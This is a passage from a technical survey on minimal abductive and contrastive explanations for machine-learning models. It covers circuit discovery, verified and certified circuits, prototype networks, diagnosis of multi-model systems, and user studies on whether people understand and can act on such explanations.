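Suppose a neural network ends in an output unit that gives the class, and take its neurons and the output unit as components. For each component, the system description contains the sentence "if this unit is not abnormal, it outputs what its weights determine". The input is fixed, and the observation is again that the class is something other than c. This is a weak fault model, so an abnormal unit may output anything. For every such network and every input, the contradiction therefore disappears if the output unit alone is abnormal, because that unit can then output another class.

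The same thing happens in a circuit example from Bertossi, where an or-gate receives a 1 directly and a 0 from an and-gate, but outputs 0 instead of 1. The only minimal diagnosis is the or-gate, which produces the output. This diagnosis is useful for a physical circuit, because the or-gate is broken. But when a network works as its developers trained it to, no unit is broken, and saying that the output unit could have output something else explains nothing.

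Leaving the output unit off the list of components doesn't help much, because a network can have many other neurons that are each a diagnosis on their own. If a neuron in the last hidden layer adds more to another class's score than to the score of c, and its output can grow without limit, a large enough value makes the other class overtake c.

To get useful answers, we have to state how a part fails. Researchers usually set the part's output to a constant, such as zero or its average value (ablation), or copy its value from another input (patching). The output unit must still stay off the list of parts that can fail, since patching it would just copy the other input's class.

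The choice between these methods can reverse the result. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a group of neurons whose output is the same nonzero value on every input for a task. Setting that output to zero may ruin the network's performance, which makes the group seem essential, but replacing it with the group's output on another input changes nothing, so the group seems irrelevant.

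The minimal sets can be informative once we have stated how parts fail. Another of their examples concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Head A does half of a task. Head B₁ does the other half and suppresses a backup, B₂, which takes over if B₁ fails. The minimal sets that can do the whole task are {A, B₁} and {A, B₂}. The minimal sets whose removal makes the whole task impossible are {A} and {B₁, B₂}. Each collection contains the minimal hitting sets of the other, as with the loan that requires an income and either a job or collateral. Someone who removed one head at a time would wrongly conclude that B₁ does nothing. Such backup heads occur in real language models.

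### Restoring a part can break the behavior

Stating how a part fails gives a strong fault model, under which a superset of a diagnosis may not be a diagnosis. Niels and Iván also show what this means for networks. In their example, part A performs a task perfectly. Two other parts always output −1 and +1, and the network adds all three outputs together. If removing a part means setting it to zero, the results are:

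| Parts kept | Does the network still perform the task? |
|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 | yes |
| A and −1 | no |
| A and +1 | no |
| A | yes |
| any set without A | no |

Deletion fails here because removing any one part from the full set of three breaks the behavior, so it keeps all three, although A alone is enough. The hitting-set duality also fails. The minimal sets whose removal breaks the behavior are {A}, {−1} and {+1}, so their only minimal hitting set contains all three parts, but the minimal set that performs the task is {A}.

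The duality proof needs monotonicity, which here means that adding parts to a working set never stops it from working. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a definition with this property. It requires the remaining parts to reproduce the network's output, within a tolerance, for every value the removed parts could take over a range of inputs, rather than for a single replacement value. Restoring a part then can't stop the set from working, because the part's real value is among those already covered. In the example, the two constant parts can only output −1 and +1, so A works alone and so does every set that contains A.

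Their proof has two conditions. The inputs that supply the replacement values must include all those on which the remaining parts have to match the network. The network must also be able to produce every combination of values that its parts can take separately. The second condition is demanding. For instance, a network with two neurons that always compute the same number cannot produce a combination in which they differ.

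Another way to keep the duality is to redefine the sets that break the behavior. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham call a set of neurons necessary if it shares a member with every set that is sufficient for the behavior. The minimal sufficient sets are then the minimal hitting sets of the necessary ones, even without monotonicity. In the example, {A} is the only minimal set of either kind. However, necessity is harder to check. With monotonicity, one can simply remove the set and test whether the rest of the network still produces the behavior. Without it, one must also check that no smaller selection of the remaining parts does.

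Probabilistic explanations, which allow some exceptions, also lack monotonicity. Bassan and colleagues prove that averaging the probability over all instances restores it, but the result describes the whole model and no longer explains an individual decision.

### How hard is it to find a minimal circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Its researchers look for circuits, which are sets of internal parts that produce a particular behavior. A circuit that is sufficient for an output is a conflict in Reiter's sense, so a minimal circuit is the internal counterpart of an abductive explanation.

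Adolfi and colleagues studied fully connected networks and treated each neuron as a part. Deciding whether a circuit of at most a given size reproduces the output for one input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem is harder still. The difficulty remains in shallower networks, and finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also intractable. Because the single-input problem is NP-complete, however, a program can translate it into a form that SAT solvers accept.

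A quasi-minimal circuit is a much weaker goal and is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it is sufficient and contains at least one known part whose removal breaks it. The whole network works and the empty set doesn't, so if the parts are removed in any fixed order, at some point removing one more part must break the circuit. Binary search can find that part in about ten tests for a network with 1,000 parts.

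The resulting circuit may contain many useless parts. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six parts, where one computes the network's output alone and the other five contribute nothing overall. A circuit with five of the six still counts as quasi-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a program by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, which removes parts one at a time if the behavior hardly changes, is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why published circuits are often not minimal. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six published circuits for preserved behavior, localization and minimality. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained language models met the criteria to varying degrees.

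### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues used a neural-network verifier to find circuits that provably match the network. They place the network and a copy reduced to the circuit side by side, feed both the same input and ask the verifier whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a set tolerance within a given distance of the chosen images. A deletion program removes a part only if the verifier rules this out. For comparison, they ran the same program with a test on sampled images instead of the verifier. They used 100 batches of images per dataset, with one circuit for each. The parts are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which detect small patterns, for the other datasets:

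| Dataset | Parts, sampling | Circuits that match throughout, sampling | Parts, verifier | Time, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the verified circuits match throughout, as verification guarantees. The guarantee added at most about three parts on average, but it took far longer to obtain than sampling, which took less than a second. The verified circuits in this table are not necessarily minimal, because the program made only one pass and set the removed parts to zero, which is not a monotonic definition.

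To study minimality, Hadad and colleagues switched to their monotonic definition. They searched for sets of up to three parts whose removal breaks the behavior and computed a smallest hitting set of those they found. As with features, no sufficient circuit can be smaller than this hitting set. In some runs, the circuit found by deletion was the same size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

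All these networks are small image classifiers, because the method depends on verifiers. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches larger models, including the language model GPT-2 Small, with a different guarantee. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, and changing a few of them can change the circuit. Anani and colleagues run a discovery program on many random subsets of the examples and decide whether a part belongs to the circuit only when the runs largely agree. With high confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to a certain number of examples would not change these decisions. The circuits for language tasks had up to 80% fewer connections than those from the ordinary program, with equal or better accuracy. However, the guarantee does not cover whether the selected parts reproduce the model's behavior, and the method uses neither conflicts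 nor diagnoses.

### Prototypes as components

A single neuron may mean nothing to a user even if it belongs to a minimal circuit, but some image classifiers have components that people can look at. ProtoPNet, introduced in 2019, stores prototypes, which are pieces of training images that are typical of a class. It measures how closely each prototype resembles some part of a new image, then scores each class by a weighted sum of these similarities. It explains its output by showing the user the most similar prototypes.

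Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show that these prototypes may not be sufficient for the prediction. In their example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. (The names of the prototypes are only for the reader, as the network has no such labels.)

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
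|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation that reports only the top prototype would be "royal beak, 8", which implies that no other similarity exceeds 8. But another image could match the royal beak equally well and have similarities of 6 and 7 for the two emperor features. Its emperor score would be 137, and the prediction would change.

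An **abductive latent explanation** is a set of facts about the network's internal representation of the image that guarantees the prediction. In the simplest version, a program adds prototypes, most similar first, until no permitted values of the others could change the class. For the penguin, two prototypes are enough: the royal beak, with a similarity of 8, and the emperor neck patch, with a similarity of 3. Because prototypes are added in order, every other similarity is at most 3. Even in the worst case for the prediction, royal scores 95 and emperor 81. The explanation includes the neck patch, a feature of the wrong species, because its low similarity limits how strong the evidence for an emperor can be.

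A second version reports how similar particular patches of the image are to individual prototypes. A patch that is very close to one prototype cannot also be close to another that is far from the first, so each reported similarity limits others. The program adds patch-prototype pairs until the prediction is certain, then removes any that are unnecessary. Neither version needs a solver, but the limits may allow combinations of similarities that no real image could produce, so the explanations can be longer than necessary.

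Soria and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on seven image datasets. With the simplest version, the average number of prototypes needed on five of them was:

| Dataset | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 217.0 | 352.0 |

They conclude from such averages that nearly all the original explanations, which they take to be the ten most similar prototypes, are misleading. The averages don't prove this, because many correct predictions on Stanford Cars, for example, may need ten or fewer prototypes. But they do show that a guarantee often takes far more prototypes than anyone would want to look at. The version with pairs was sometimes much longer, and had to list all 98,000 pairs for incorrect predictions on CUB200.

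The design of the network makes a large difference. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to several newer types of prototype network. One of them, PIP-Net, gives most prototypes a weight of zero for any one class, so few similarities can affect a given score. The table shows the smallest average number of prototypes for each network, leaving out the versions that use pairs:

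| Dataset | ProtoPNet | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 199 | 103 |
| Oxford Pets | 99 | 30 |
| CUB200 | 314 | 18 |

PIP-Net was between 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points less accurate than ProtoPNet. Eighteen prototypes may still be too many for a user, but that is far fewer than 314.

This work uses the half of the theory that deals with minimal conflicts. The 2025 paper leaves the other half, contrastive explanations, for future work.

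### Finding the neurons behind a wrong output

Using these methods does not require knowing whether the output is correct, but finding a fault does, because there is no fault unless the output contradicts a statement of what it should have been. For an image classifier, this statement is usually the correct label.

Even when the correct label is known, it is unclear what a faulty neuron would be. A logic gate has a specified function, such as outputting 1 when both inputs are 1, and it is faulty if it doesn't perform that function. A neuron's only specification is its trained weights, and its output matches them even when the network's answer is wrong. One could instead call a neuron faulty if different weights would have given the right answer, but then the output layer could be blamed for every mistake, because adding a constant to the correct class's score fixes any single one. That change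 may spoil many other predictions, so the observation should also include inputs that the network already classifies correctly.

*NNrepair* (2021) looks for the responsible components inside a neural network. The program learns which patterns of neuron activity go with correct predictions of each class. When the network misclassifies an input, the program compares the neurons' activity with the pattern for the correct label and marks the neurons that differ as suspect. It then selects the incoming connections that influence those neurons more on misclassified inputs than on correctly classified ones, and looks for new weights for these connections by solving constraints.

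The last step resembles diagnosis because it looks for a change that makes the network consistent with the right answers. But the suspected components come from a statistical comparison rather than from conflicts, so they may not form a minimal set, and changing them may not correct the error. *DeepFault* (2019) is further from model-based diagnosis. It uses test inputs to identify "highly erroneous" neurons, then generates new inputs that activate them, which helps testers find more failures.

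### Diagnosing systems made of several models

Diagnosis in the strict sense is easier to apply when the components are whole programs, because each has a job that someone can state. A self-driving car may have separate programs that detect obstacles from laser scans (lidar) and from camera images. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) represents the possible tests as a graph that connects each test to the modules it involves. One test compares the obstacles that the lidar and camera programs report.

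Suppose a car also has a radar program, and only the lidar program reports an obstacle. If working programs always agree, the minimal conflicts are {lidar, camera} and {lidar, radar}, and the minimal diagnoses are {lidar} and {camera, radar}. We can find these diagnoses without knowing whether the obstacle exists, because we compare the programs with each other instead of with the correct output. But this comparison alone does not show which diagnosis is right. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) finds a similar limit for a system that estimates a vehicle's position, where the tests can identify the faulty module for certain only if there is just one. Comparing the programs also fails to reveal a mistake that they all make.

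*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) also uses Reiter's definition of a minimal diagnosis to detect unfamiliar situations in sensor networks and computer vision.

Work on teams of language-model agents uses the word "diagnosis" more loosely. Three systems from 2026 examine the record of a failed run:

- AgentLocate, from *Who Broke the System?* (2026), identifies the agent responsible and the earliest step that decided the failure.
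- MAScope, from *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), first works out how the agents are connected, then uses this to decide which of 14 types of failure occurred.
- *EAIR* (2026) has one agent identify a failure and cite the steps that show it, a second change the workflow, and a third review the change. It then reruns the workflow and checks the new record.

All three resemble diagnosis, but they evaluate the record of a run instead of computing conflicts from a description of how each agent should behave. AgentLocate also returns a single agent and a single step, which fits poorly with failures that need several faults at once. EAIR's rerun is the closest to a diagnostic test, because it checks whether changing a component removes the failure. A successful rerun shows that the change was enough, but not that all of it was needed or that no other repair would have worked.

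## Do people understand these explanations?

A minimal set can be correct and quick to compute but still useless to the person who receives it. Researchers have tested understanding by checking whether people can state what an explanation means, predict what the model will do with new inputs, or follow the reasoning without too much effort. Many have also asked people how clear or satisfying they find an explanation. These opinions are easier to measure but may have little to do with understanding.

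The most direct evidence would be experiments that give people exactly computed abductive or contrastive explanations and then test what they have learned, but two searches of the preprint repository arXiv found none. Some may exist, since the searches did not cover other databases. User tests are scarce even for counterfactual explanations, which are much more popular. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any user testing.

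### Predicting the model's output

Warren and colleagues' own experiment comes close to the missing test, although they do not describe it in those terms. They asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge a driver to be over the legal alcohol limit. The app applied a known formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the stomach was full. In a training phase of 40 cases, participants saw the correct answer after each guess, together with a sentence that depended on their group:

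- The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four.
- The causal group would read that John was over the limit because he drank four units.
- The control group would read only that John was over the limit.

Everyone then judged 40 new cases without any help. The table gives the accuracy over both phases and the average total scores on two questionnaires:

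| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was 4.6 percentage points, between the counterfactual and control groups. That is nearly 0.6 standard deviations by the reported figures, but the paper gives the effect size as 0.22.

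Each counterfactual changed a single feature, and applying the formula confirmed that the change reversed the verdict. A single feature that can change the outcome is always a minimal set, so each counterfactual was a contrastive explanation plus an example of a new value. The experiment offers some evidence that exact contrastive explanations help people predict a model's output, at least when the explanations contain only one feature.

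The causal sentences were not abductive explanations. By the hitting-set duality, the number of units belongs to every abductive explanation of John's result, but it need not be sufficient alone, since a heavier man who drank four units over a whole evening might be under the limit. The comparison between the two groups therefore doesn't show whether "why?" or "why not?" explanations work better.

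Participants in all groups improved between the phases on gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each, but not on the numerical features. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) mentions this kind of difference in its review of user tests. It calls their results mixed and sometimes inconclusive, and suggests that familiarity with the subject and the type of feature may matter more than the explanation.

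The closest precedent for abductive explanations is the user study in the 2018 paper that introduced Anchors, whose rules list feature values that are usually enough for the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin recruited students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw one or two explanations, then predicted the model's output on new inputs or answered "I don't know". When they made a prediction, students who saw Anchors rules were generally right more often than those who saw LIME's feature weights, and they needed less time.

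An abductive explanation has the same form as an Anchors rule, so readers could use it in the same way. When a new input matches the explanation, they can be certain of the class. But abductive explanations are often longer than Anchors rules, so fewer inputs match them. Readers would therefore make fewer mistakes but would have to answer "I don't know" more often.

People who can predict a model's output may still not know when it is wrong. Chen (2022) argues in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that people can learn from explanations where a model draws the line between classes, but can't learn where it errs without some intuition of their own about the task. This applies to exact explanations too. A doctor who knows the three measurements behind a "high risk" prediction still needs medical knowledge to judge whether the patient is really at risk.

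### Stating what an explanation means

Xuan, Small and colleagues tested comprehension more directly in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. A simple model, either a decision tree or a logistic regression, used measurements such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone was at high risk of a disease. One type of explanation was a counterfactual, for example that the person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30.

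Participants judged statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. For the counterfactual, some judged whether a BMI of 30 would have been enough without any change in glucose. Others judged whether a smaller change in both values would have left the result the same. Both answers depend on a counterfactual explanation being supposed to report the smallest change that works, so the questions tested whether people grasp a form of minimality.

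Only 53% answered correctly, and a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. Participants did better with a bar chart of feature importance (68%) and with a diagram of how two measurements affect the prediction (85%). They did no better when they saw the whole model (50%), so people don't necessarily understand a model that is simple enough to print.

Contrastive explanations require the same inference. The explanation {job, collateral} means that the bank could refuse an applicant who lost both, but would not refuse one who lost only one of them. The result suggests that many readers would miss the second part. It doesn't show how well people would understand an abductive explanation, whose guarantee holds whatever the other features are, because none of the four types of explanation in the experiment gave such a guarantee.

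### Grouping and removing details

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested explanations that a program derives exactly from logical rules written by hand rather than learned from data. Participants saw two examples of a category, such as slow-growing cacti, each with an explanation listing the attributes responsible for its classification. They then classified six new cacti without explanations. They repeated the task with flowers and mushrooms.

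The experiment compared full explanations with explanations simplified in two ways, clustering and removal. One of the rules classifies a flower as scented if it has spiky leaves, has a flower head larger than its leaves, and grows in water or mud. Clustering replaces "water" in an explanation with "water or mud", since either satisfies the rule. Removal deletes "spiky leaves" if all the flowers under consideration have them.

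Both operations have counterparts among minimal sets. An inflated explanation would contain "water or mud", and removal corresponds to adding the constraint that every flower has spiky leaves.

Four groups saw full explanations (19 people), explanations with clustering (19), with removal (15) or with both (44). These add up to 97, but the paper gives a total of 99. The type of explanation accounted for about 8% of the variation in accuracy, calculated from the published test statistic. People who saw clustered explanations classified more accurately than those who saw full ones, both with removal (p = 0.016) and without it (p = 0.009). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect. Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy.

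Removal seemed to save time. People who saw explanations with both simplifications answered faster than those who saw full explanations and those who saw explanations with only clustering. The second comparison is more informative because those two groups differed only in removal. The group that saw explanations with only removal was not significantly faster than the group that saw full explanations, but it was also the smallest group. Neither simplification made people significantly more confident.

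These results are fragile. The p-values for accuracy appear to be uncorrected, although six pairs of groups could be compared. Multiplying each by six, the simplest correction, raises them to 0.054 and 0.096, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In *Towards Observing the Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and colleagues describe an earlier version of the experiment, which found no effect on accuracy or confidence among 71 students. The students had to decide whether a plant or mushroom was "dangerous", and the researchers suspected that participants chose that answer to be safe. They also thought that the full explanations might already have been easy enough to understand.

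Even so, the 2026 experiment gives some support to inflated explanations. It gives less support to the idea that deleting superfluous features improves understanding, which is the main reason for wanting a minimal set. Deletion may mainly save the reader time. However, the full explanations mentioned at most six attributes, and deletion might help more when an explanation would otherwise mention 50.

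### Which explanations do people prefer?

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, looked for the best length by asking 280 people to rate explanations of credit-risk predictions. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three features. The table gives the share of positive ratings:

| Features mentioned | Understandable | Detailed enough |
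|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 75% | about 35% |
| 2 | over 80% | about 50% |
| 3 | slightly lower than for 2 | about 60% |

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that explanations have a "sweet spot" of medium complexity, beyond which they become less valuable to users. But the effect of adding features depended on the type of explanation. Explanations of the form "because of X, the prediction is P", which most resemble abductive explanations, became more understandable with each added feature. Ratings of ordinary counterfactuals hardly depended on the number of features. Only a more complicated type, which combined a counterfactual with an "even if" clause, became less understandable with more features.

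The experiment therefore found no limit for the simple "because" explanations, and it could not have found one above three features. It can't show how people would react to the recidivism trees' abductive explanations, which typically have 14 conditions. It does suggest that people may find the shortest possible explanation inadequate.

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) report a similar preference for detail. They gave 698 laypeople a written scenario about an automated decision and asked them to rank six explanations of it. Overall, people preferred the complete explanation, which listed all the causes, to those that selected a few causes or compared the case with another. They ranked it highest even for understandability.

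The refused loan was an exception, where people preferred a counterfactual about what would have led to approval, or a comparison with someone who got the loan. For a late arrival predicted by a driving app, they ranked a comparison with the user's usual journey about as highly as the complete explanation. This suggests that contrastive explanations suit people who have received bad news and want to know what would have made the difference. But the participants only ranked the texts, and nobody tested whether they understood them.

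Such rankings can be misleading. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of presenting logical proofs, including trees and written text. Most people preferred short, tree-shaped proofs, but their performance on questions about the proofs did not reflect this preference. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app for insulin doses, in which contrastive rules made people feel they understood the system better but did not help them predict its advice.

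### Does minimality match how people explain things?

Researchers who advocate short or contrastive explanations often cite psychology. Tim Miller's 2019 survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on research about how people explain things to each other. Two of its main findings are that everyday explanations are contrastive and selected. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They pick one or two causes rather than expecting a full list, and favor those that are unusual or matter to the listener.

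Contrastive explanations partly meet people's demand for contrast. With two classes, "why was I refused?" already means "why was I refused instead of approved?", and a contrastive explanation answers it. With more classes, the program has to target the class the person has in mind, as with the student who wanted an A. People also seem to compare themselves with others, since such comparisons were popular in Ahn and Alikhani's loan scenario. A program could answer "why did my friend get the loan and not me?" by allowing each free feature to take only the applicant's value or the friend's. The minimal sets would then contain the differences that account for the two decisions.

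Minimality removes features that are superfluous given the others, but it does not select causes in Miller's sense, because it does not favor unusual ones or ones that the listener cares about. The explanation that deletion finds depends on the order in which it tries the features, whereas a person would choose differently. In written comments, 135 of Ahn and Alikhani's participants justified their rankings by referring to particular features; one wrote that "income matters". A correct minimal set may fail to convince a reader if it omits the feature they consider decisive.

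*Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports experiments on whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Participants diagnosed aliens with two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each. People preferred the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence about how common the diseases were to choose the pair. Unambiguous evidence could overcome this preference.

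The choice resembles that between {X1} and {X2, A2} in the full adder. Both are minimal diagnoses, so subset-minimality gives no reason to prefer either. Lombrozo's participants preferred the smallest set, and being smallest is a stronger requirement than being subset-minimal.

It is also unclear whether the preference applies to explanations of predictions. People had to guess which diseases the alien had, and they judged the simpler guess more likely to be true. The facts used to explain a prediction, such as an applicant's income and job, are already known.

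This difference does not explain why Liedeker and colleagues' participants wanted more features. The reason may be that each of Lombrozo's diagnoses accounted for both symptoms, so choosing the shorter one left nothing unexplained. By contrast, a credit-risk explanation that mentions only the most important feature leaves out others that contributed. People may want the fewest causes that fully account for the result, which is roughly what a smallest abductive explanation provides. But unless someone tells readers that the list is sufficient, two features may look as incomplete as any other short list.

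### Why an omitted feature may still matter

An explanation that leaves out most of the features may lead people to conclude that those features do not matter. The image experiment in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) provides direct evidence that people reason this way. Participants saw counterfactual images of invented animals and had to work out which features a classifier used. Twenty-nine of them said that they saw no change in the background and therefore considered it irrelevant. They were right that it was irrelevant, but its color did change subtly in the images.

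*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine people without training in machine learning, who looked at explanations of a decision about a credit-card limit. One of them took a feature's absence from the counterfactual as evidence that its current value had helped the applicant.

The related belief that the listed features must be the most important was much more common. Seven of the nine interviewees held it about the counterfactual. In the earlier experiment with 200 people, only 39% recognized that a counterfactual about glucose and BMI does not show whether these are the most influential of the seven measurements. That experiment had no separate question about the omitted measurements, so it is only indirect evidence of what people believed about them.

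The loan example shows why the inference fails. Recall the applicant with an income, a job and collateral, who hears that {income, collateral} explains the approval and concludes that the job did not matter. The bank's rule gives these decisions:

| Income | Collateral | With a job | Without a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | approved | approved |
| yes | no | **approved** | **refused** |
| no | yes | refused | refused |
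| no | no | refused | refused |

The explanation covers only the first row. It guarantees that the job doesn't matter as long as the applicant keeps both the income and the collateral. The applicant has dropped this condition and believes the job never matters, but in the second row it decides the outcome. An applicant who relied on this belief might leave the job, later sell the collateral, and be surprised when the bank refuses the next loan.

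Even a careful reader could not tell from the explanation alone whether an omitted feature matters. Suppose the bank gives the explanation {income, job} both to this applicant and to the second applicant, who has no collateral. For the second applicant, {income, job} is the only abductive explanation, so collateral is irrelevant to the approval. But the first applicant's approval has another abductive explanation that includes collateral, so a reader who inferred from {income, job} that collateral was irrelevant would be wrong in that case.

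Contrastive explanations cause the same problem. If the bank reports only {income}, the first applicant may conclude that neither the job nor the collateral matters, although losing both would lead to a refusal.

The belief that listed features are the most important is easier to defend. Features in smaller contrastive explanations have higher causal responsibility, so no feature can have higher responsibility than those in a smallest contrastive explanation. The interviewees would have been right if "important" meant having high responsibility and the counterfactual had changed as few features as possible. But omitted features may be equally important. In the earlier example with four features in a row, {b, c} is a smallest contrastive explanation, yet a and d have the same responsibility as b and c. If a contrastive explanation is minimal but not smallest, the features it omits may even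 be more important. For example, {job, collateral} omits income, which has twice the responsibility of either.

### Can better presentation prevent the misreading?

Showing people several explanations at once did not reliably correct their misunderstandings in Xuan and colleagues' interviews. People saw a counterfactual next to a feature-importance chart and curves showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies. Together these contained all the information participants needed, but they tended to choose one explanation they liked and either interpret the others as confirming it or ignore them. In the next stage, a chatbot answered people's questions with suitable explanations, but this did not reliably correct them either. One person still treated the features in the counterfactual as the important ones after reading about feature importance.

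A more explicit method worked better in an online experiment with 316 people, which used the chart and the curves but not counterfactuals. Some participants could question a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation could not answer their question. For others, the chatbot also supplied an explanation that could. Everyone then answered questions about new cases without the chatbot. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions for which people correctly chose "cannot tell from this explanation":

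| Help during the learning phase | Feature importance | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| a short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| chatbot that also supplies the missing explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People in the last group also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. They spent about 16 minutes on the task, compared with 10 for those who had only the note, so some of the gain may come from the extra time and practice. Even with the most help, they gave wrong answers to more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

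Explaining what the omitted features could still do would similarly help people understand a minimal set. The bank could tell the applicant, "Your income and collateral were enough for approval. Your job would also have been enough in place of the collateral." When there are too many alternatives to list, the bank could name the other relevant features and warn that they may matter if the applicant's circumstances change. For decision trees, at least, these features can be computed quickly enough to include.

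## Do these explanations help people decide, contest or repair?

Someone who understands an explanation may still be unable to act on it. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the classifier's advice, an applicant may want to change or contest the result, and a developer may want to correct the fault behind a wrong prediction. Researchers have studied each of these uses, but mostly with explanations other than minimal sets, which makes much of the evidence indirect.

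### Deciding whether to follow advice

An explanation improves decisions if people accept more of the correct advice or reject more of the incorrect advice. Agreeing with the model more often is not a benefit in itself. An abductive explanation lists values that guarantee the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct, so it can expose a mistake only if the reader knows that those values should not have been enough. For example, a loan officer who reads that an applicant's income and job guaranteed approval might object that debts should have counted too.

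Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), tested "abductive" explanations, but they use the word in a different sense. They classify explanations by the reasoning that the reader has to do:

- With an inductive explanation, the reader sees similar examples and infers a rule.
- With an abductive explanation, the reader sees highlighted parts of an image or text and guesses which of them caused the output.
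- With a deductive explanation, the reader gets both the reasons and the rule that connects them to the output.

The highlights came from LIME for texts and from a similar program, Grad-CAM, for images, and were not minimal sufficient sets. The deductive style is closer to an abductive explanation in the logical sense, where the listed values and the classifier together imply the class. But the deductive explanations in this experiment did not guarantee the class either. For images they were sentences written by another neural network, and for texts they were lists of weighted words from LIME.

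In the experiment, 659 people identified a handwritten digit and 665 others judged whether a review was good, average or bad. Each person saw one case, the model's answer, and either one style of explanation or none. The model was wrong on half of the cases chosen for each style. The table shows how each style multiplied the odds that people agreed with the model, compared with no explanation. (A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1.) A dash means no significant effect.

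| Cases | Inductive | Abductive (highlights) | Deductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, model confident | 3.8 | 0.29 | – |
| Images, model unsure | 3.7 | 5.3 | – |
| Texts, model confident | – | 0.41 | – |
| Texts, model unsure | 2.8 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Highlights made people much more likely to agree with the model when its confidence was low and less likely to agree when its confidence was high. The effect should be the reverse if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

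No style of explanation significantly improved people's accuracy. On images where the model was confident, the odds of a correct answer fell by about four-fifths with examples and by about two-thirds with deductive explanations. Examples lowered accuracy mostly when the model was wrong. On texts, no style significantly changed accuracy. People took at least twice as long with an explanation as without one.

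However, each explanation style in these comparisons had its own cases, and only one case represented each combination of difficulty, model confidence and correctness. Differences between styles may therefore come from the digits used. Examples had the opposite result in a mushroom-picking experiment with 501 participants, where nearest-neighbor examples, the same type as the inductive explanations here, helped people most.

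Cau and colleagues also summarize two earlier experiments with rule-based explanations, which are more like abductive explanations. In the first, Buçinca and colleagues gave people nutrition advice with either examples or the general rules behind it. When the advice was wrong, people answered correctly more often with examples than with rules, but said they trusted the AI more with rules. When the task was to predict the AI's output, people did almost equally well with both, and they trusted the AI more with examples. Testing whether people can predict a model's output is therefore a poor way to judge whether an explanation will improve their decisions.

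In the second experiment, on advice for people managing diabetes, van der Waa and colleagues found that both "if … then …" rules and examples made people more likely to follow the advice than no explanation did, with no significant difference between the two. An exact rule might be even more persuasive, because people could mistake its guarantee about the model for a fact about the patient.

### Changing an outcome

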